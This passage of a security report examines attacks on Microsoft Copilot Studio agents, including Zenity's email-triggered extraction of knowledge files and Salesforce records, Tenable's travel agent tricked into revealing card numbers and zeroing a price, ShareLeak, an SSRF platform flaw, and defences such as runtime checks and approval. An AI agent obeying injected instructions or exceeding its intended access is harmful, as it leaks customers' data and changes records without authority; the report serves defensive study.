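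The safer default therefore protected only chat agents, because makers of autonomous agents had to switch it off. Copilot Studio then showed these makers a warning about maker credentials for doing what the guide required, and people learn to click past such warnings.

A Microsoft notice reposted in Ferreira's *Configure triggers with end user credentials for seamless event driven automation* set 2 June 2025 as the general release date for triggers that run on the end user's credentials instead of the maker's. A maker would share the agent, and each recipient would turn it on with their own login and let it run in the background. But according to the guide, triggers could still use only the maker's credentials in May 2026, and the later notice that itelio reposted scheduled the feature's public preview for that July. The release appears to have slipped by more than a year. The feature also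 suits personal tasks, such as sorting one's own email, better than processing supplier invoices in a shared mailbox, which belongs to no single user.

The administrators' block on maker credentials was also slow to arrive. Microsoft's roadmap entry *Block the use of maker-provided credentials for authentication* (2026) still listed it as in development in July 2026, ten months after the preview began. The block also provides no other login for unattended agents.

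Agents can now have their own identities, separate from those of their makers and users. On 30 November 2026, KBY Technologies' *Copilot Studio Entra Agent ID* reported that Copilot Studio gives every new agent an identity in Entra and that customers can't opt out. Administrators therefore get a directory entry for each new agent, but the identity doesn't by itself determine whose permissions the agent's tools use.

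The agent accounts that Moore announced in October 2026 come closer to a solution. He described agents that belong to the organisation and stay in place when employees change jobs or leave. Microsoft's 11 November post, *Where do I govern my Copilot Studio agents?*, says that supported agents can have their own Microsoft 365 account and join Teams and Outlook "with scoped permissions". An invoice agent with such an account could have access to the invoice mailbox and little else, and it would not depend on an employee's login.

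This option only covers supported agents, so companies still have to find and rebuild older ones that run on a maker's login. Someone also has to decide how much access each account gets, and a hurried maker or administrator can grant too much as easily as Jill could lend out her own access. If an agent doesn't require users to sign in, strangers can still use whatever access its account has.

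## What staged attacks on test agents show

A scan can find agents that are open to strangers, but finding out what a stranger could make an agent do requires attacking it. Security researchers have mostly run such attacks on agents they built themselves and filled with invented data.

In one early demonstration, Bargury attacked a different product, the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. He showed the attack in a second Black Hat talk, "Living off Microsoft Copilot", the day after he presented his fifteen issues.

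Zenity's *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot* lists six demonstrations. In three of them, an attacker who has already taken over an employee's account misuses Copilot, for example to write phishing emails in that employee's style. The other three need no account. *Microsoft's AI Copilot can be weaponized as an 'automated phishing machine'* (Lazzaro, 2024) describes one of these. The attacker emails an employee and passes off his own bank details as those of a trusted company. When the employee later asks Copilot for that company's details, Copilot can find the email and give the attacker's account number. In Zenity's demonstration, the answer still cited the original files, so it looked reliable.

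The sender of an email could therefore change what Copilot told an employee. But the employee still had to ask the question and make the payment, and could have phoned the supplier before paying. An agent that starts when an email arrives and acts on what it reads doesn't need an employee to take either step.

Microsoft said it was working with Bargury on the problems, but researchers kept finding new attacks. According to the programmer Simon Willison, the security firm Aim Labs reported an attack on the same assistant in January 2025 that first had to get past Microsoft's defence against prompt injection. In December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three more ways to steal data through an email, all found at the security company Cato Networks. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that Microsoft had closed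 all three by 15 November. The victim didn't have to open the email, but did have to ask Copilot something that led it to retrieve the message.

### A copy of McKinsey's agent

In 2025 Zenity attacked an autonomous agent built in Copilot Studio. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes it as a simplified copy, with the same mechanics, of a McKinsey agent that Microsoft had promoted in a video in late October 2024. The McKinsey agent was apparently the client-intake agent from Microsoft's customer story. Any email to a customer service inbox started the copy, which looked up the responsible employee in a knowledge file, fetched the customer's history from Salesforce, a customer database, and emailed the employee a summary.

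Zenity's researchers then emailed the inbox as outsiders. One email got the agent to reply with the names of its knowledge sources, and another got a list of its tools, including an internal search tool that Microsoft doesn't show to users. The researchers could then use those names to request specific data. A third email returned the whole knowledge file, and a fourth returned customer records from Salesforce. Nobody at the receiving end had to click or approve anything.

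The copy's knowledge file had only about ten rows, though Zenity Labs says an agent could leak about 100 at a time. The attacker received dozens of customer records, as many as fitted in one email, although Zenity's article refers to the company's "entire" customer database. An attacker could presumably have written again for more. *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that the records came from a Salesforce test account. Zenity didn't attack McKinsey's own agent, which may have had safeguards that a promotional video wouldn't show.

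Zenity reported the attack on 21 February 2025, and Microsoft confirmed it on 13 March. Eleven days later, Microsoft released autonomous agents for general use. It issued a fix on 24 April, so for a month any customer could deploy one while Microsoft knew about an attack it hadn't yet stopped. Microsoft rated the problem critical and paid Zenity $8,000.

Zenity's emails no longer worked after the fix. Microsoft gave no details, but Zenity concluded from its own tests that Microsoft had mainly added a filter that recognises such messages. An attacker can phrase the same request in countless ways, so Zenity expected other versions to get through. *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025), published by Office 365 IT Pros, an independent site for Microsoft administrators, admits to an instinctive suspicion of security vendors' reports but takes this one seriously because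 Microsoft did.

### A free trip from a travel agent

Tenable, another security company, tested a chat agent that booked holidays. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (11 December 2025) describes how its researchers filled a SharePoint list with fake customers and fake card numbers. They gave the agent tools to create, read and update reservations, and instructions that restricted what it should do. According to Petri's *Researchers Discover Major Data-Leak Risk in Microsoft Copilot Studio AI Agents*, the attack bypassed the agent's identity checks.

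The agent refused to answer when the researchers first asked what it could do. When they reworded the request to resemble an instruction from the maker, it listed its tools.

Tenable's researchers got the card details with a plain request. They had chosen a tool that reads one reservation at a time, expecting this to keep customers to their own bookings. When they asked for reservations 23 to 25, the agent ran the tool three times and returned the card details for each. The tool accepted any reservation number, and nothing outside the model checked whose reservation it was. This is closer to an ordinary access-control mistake than to prompt injection, and a better filter for hostile wording might not have caught the request, which contained none.

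The researchers then told the agent to change the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0, and it did. Customers had good reason to change their dates or number of guests, but the update tool could write to every field in the reservation, including the price. Petri notes that the weakness was not in the platform's code. A company that built the same agent would have to fix its own design.

### The chain behind the attacks

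Both attacks depended on the same few conditions, and each condition gives a defender a place to intervene.

| Link in the chain | Zenity's copy | Tenable's travel agent | What breaks the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | Email from anyone | Chat messages from customers | Limits on who can reach the agent; filters |
| Private data | Account file, Salesforce records | Every customer's reservation | Access to fewer records |
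| A tool that can send or change something | Email to any address | Updates to any field | Fixed recipients; read-only fields |
| No human check | Email left without review | Price changed without review | Approval before the tool runs |

Willison calls the combination of private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". The term describes leaks well, but an agent that holds nothing confidential can still do damage if it can change a price or delete a booking. Tenable got a free trip from its test agent without using secret data or sending any data out.

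Zenity advises makers to list the exact addresses that may trigger an agent. That suits an agent that handles orders from twenty known suppliers, but a customer service inbox has to accept mail from strangers. Restricting outgoing mail would have suited Zenity's copy better, because the agent only needed to write to colleagues. *Microsoft Copilot Studio Agent Security Risks*, an assessment by the security vendor Adversa AI, recommends limiting agents that read untrusted input to internal recipients. That limit would have stopped both of Zenity's data thefts without interfering with the agent's work, though an attacker could still have had the agent send employees false information.

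Tenable's agent also shows why a permission is stronger than an instruction. An instruction never to change prices usually works, but a customer can keep rewording the request until the model complies. If the prices are in a separate SharePoint list that the agent can read but not edit, the agent can't change them whatever the model outputs. Similarly, a tool that returns only the signed-in customer's reservations protects card numbers better than an instruction to verify identity, which relies on the model to judge whether a customer has proved who she is.

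Tenable therefore tells companies to split up their data stores and restrict updates to particular fields. This is more work than writing a sentence of instructions, and it loses some of the speed that attracts people to low-code tools.

### Flaws in Microsoft's own software

Even a careful maker can't prevent a flaw in the platform itself. In 2024 Tenable found one in a feature that lets agents send web requests. Copilot Studio was supposed to block requests to Microsoft's internal systems. Tenable's *SSRFing the Web with the Help of Copilot Studio* explains how researchers bypassed this protection and made Microsoft's server fetch internal information for them, an attack called server-side request forgery. Through this attack they obtained keys that gave them read and write access to an internal database.

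For this attack, Tenable's researchers built an agent and configured its web request themselves, so the danger came from a hostile maker rather than a stranger fooling the language model in the chat. The flaw was serious because customers shared the infrastructure that Tenable reached. Adversa AI says the flaw gave access to other customers' data, but Tenable tested from several tenants and found no such data immediately accessible.

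Tenable's *TRA-2024-32* (2024) lists versions before 31 July 2024 as affected. Microsoft declared the flaw fully mitigated on 6 August, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Vulnerability Led to Information Disclosure*. Adversa AI lists two more platform flaws from that year, one of which let an attacker without an account gain extra privileges through the website for building agents. Microsoft fixed both on its own servers.

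An attack made public in 2026 falls between a platform flaw and a badly designed agent. The security firm Capsule Security, which named the attack ShareLeak, found that an outsider could enter instructions in a SharePoint form and make a Copilot Studio agent email customer data to an address the outsider chose. Adversa AI reports that Microsoft's safety mechanism flagged the request as suspicious, but the email still went out. Data policies didn't stop it either.

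Capsule reported ShareLeak seven months after Microsoft had fixed Zenity's attack. This time the outside text came in through a form, but the data again left by email, much as Zenity had predicted. Microsoft patched the flaw on 15 January 2026. In MITRE's official record, *CVE-2026-21520*, Microsoft classified it as command injection, the category for conventional software that treats data as commands. Microsoft thereby treated the flaw as a defect in its own product and not merely as a customer's poor choice of settings.

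Claw Times, a news site, reported that the patch had not fully stopped data from leaking. The other accounts don't support this. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) describes the flaw as patched. Claw Times may have confused the patch with the filter that failed before it.

### Checks while an agent is running

Copilot Studio has built-in filters for hostile text from users and from outside sources such as emails. Microsoft says in its documentation that custom agents are "secure by default" and that the filters block such attacks. The filters do stop known attacks and make others take more work, but ShareLeak shows that Microsoft's claim is too strong.

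In September 2025 Microsoft previewed another check, this one on what an agent is about to do. Before an agent calls a tool, Copilot Studio sends details to an outside system, including the recent conversation, the results of earlier tools and the inputs the agent has chosen. The outside system can be Microsoft Defender, another company's product or the customer's own software. In a hypothetical example Microsoft gives developers, an agent is about to email a customer with a blind copy to an unknown address. The system blocks the email because of that address, even if the original request looked innocent.

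Microsoft (2026) published three scenarios for Defender in January. One closely resembles Zenity's test. A finance agent reads every message sent to an invoice mailbox, and a stranger emails it instructions to search its knowledge file and send back the results. Defender blocks the search before it runs. In another scenario, an employee plants instructions in a shared document to obtain a file he isn't allowed to open, and Defender blocks the outgoing email. Microsoft's researchers take the risk seriously enough to compare an agent's ability to call tools to running code. But Microsoft didn't publish the share of attacks that Defender catches or how often it blocks legitimate work. The finance agent is also hard to protect because it has to email confirmations to outsiders. A rule that allows only internal recipients won't work, so Defender has to distinguish a proper reply from a leak.

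The check also has gaps in coverage:

- It doesn't run until administrators set it up. Microsoft says this takes configuration in both Defender and Power Platform.
- The outside system has one second to answer. If it doesn't, the tool runs by default, although administrators can choose to block it instead.
- Copilot Studio skips the check for agents that use classic orchestration, a gap that doesn't affect autonomous agents.

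Letting the tool run when the check fails keeps agents working during an outage, but it's the wrong choice for an agent that can send customer records outside the company. Even when Defender blocks nothing, the integration logs agents' outbound tool calls in Purview, Microsoft's compliance product (Directions on Microsoft, 2025).

Human approval can stop an attack that every automated check has missed. A reviewer who saw an email containing dozens of customer records and addressed to a stranger would probably have stopped Zenity's attack. After Capsule found a similar weakness in Salesforce's agents, Salesforce fixed the reported case and made human confirmation the default for agents' email actions, according to Claw Times. Adversa AI says Copilot Studio's autonomous agents don't ask for approval of each action by default.

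Approval takes up people's time, though, and defeats part of the purpose of an autonomous agent. Someone who has to approve 300 emails a day will soon approve them without reading them. It makes more sense to let routine messages to colleagues go out automatically and hold for approval those with an outside recipient or an unusual number of records.

### Have criminals used these attacks?

The tests prove that an agent with a certain design could leak data or change a record. They don't measure how many companies have such agents or how often an attack on one would succeed. Zenity and Tenable reported the messages that worked but not how many failed, so readers can't calculate a success rate even for the companies' own test agents.

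They also had a reason to pick alarming examples. Zenity sells run-time protection for Copilot Studio agents, Tenable's article ends by promoting its AI security product, and Microsoft sells Defender. Microsoft confirmed Zenity's attack and patched the flaw Capsule used, so these interests don't undermine the basic finding, but they are a reason to be cautious about claims of scale. Mitchell, for instance, repeats Zenity's warning that more than 3,500 public-facing agents remained open to similar attacks, but doesn't say how many of them held anything worth stealing.

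None of these reports describes a confirmed case in which criminals stole a customer's data through prompt injection of a Copilot Studio agent. Microsoft's advisory listed ShareLeak as not exploited, and GCVE's *CVE-2024-38206* (2024), a vulnerability database entry, records no exploitation of the 2024 platform flaw. Zenity's researchers took a confidential document from a real company's open agent in 2024, but they were looking for weaknesses to report.

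The Salesforce data thefts of summer 2025 that Mitchell describes used older methods. Attackers contacted Workday employees, posing as human resources or IT staff. In the attack on Google, they tricked administrators into installing a fake data tool. Because deceiving people still worked, criminals had less need to deceive agents.

Theft through an agent would also be hard to spot, because the agent uses tools and permissions it is supposed to have. Office 365 IT Pros says that finding the one record that shows 500 customers' details going to a foreign address is like looking for a needle in a haystack.
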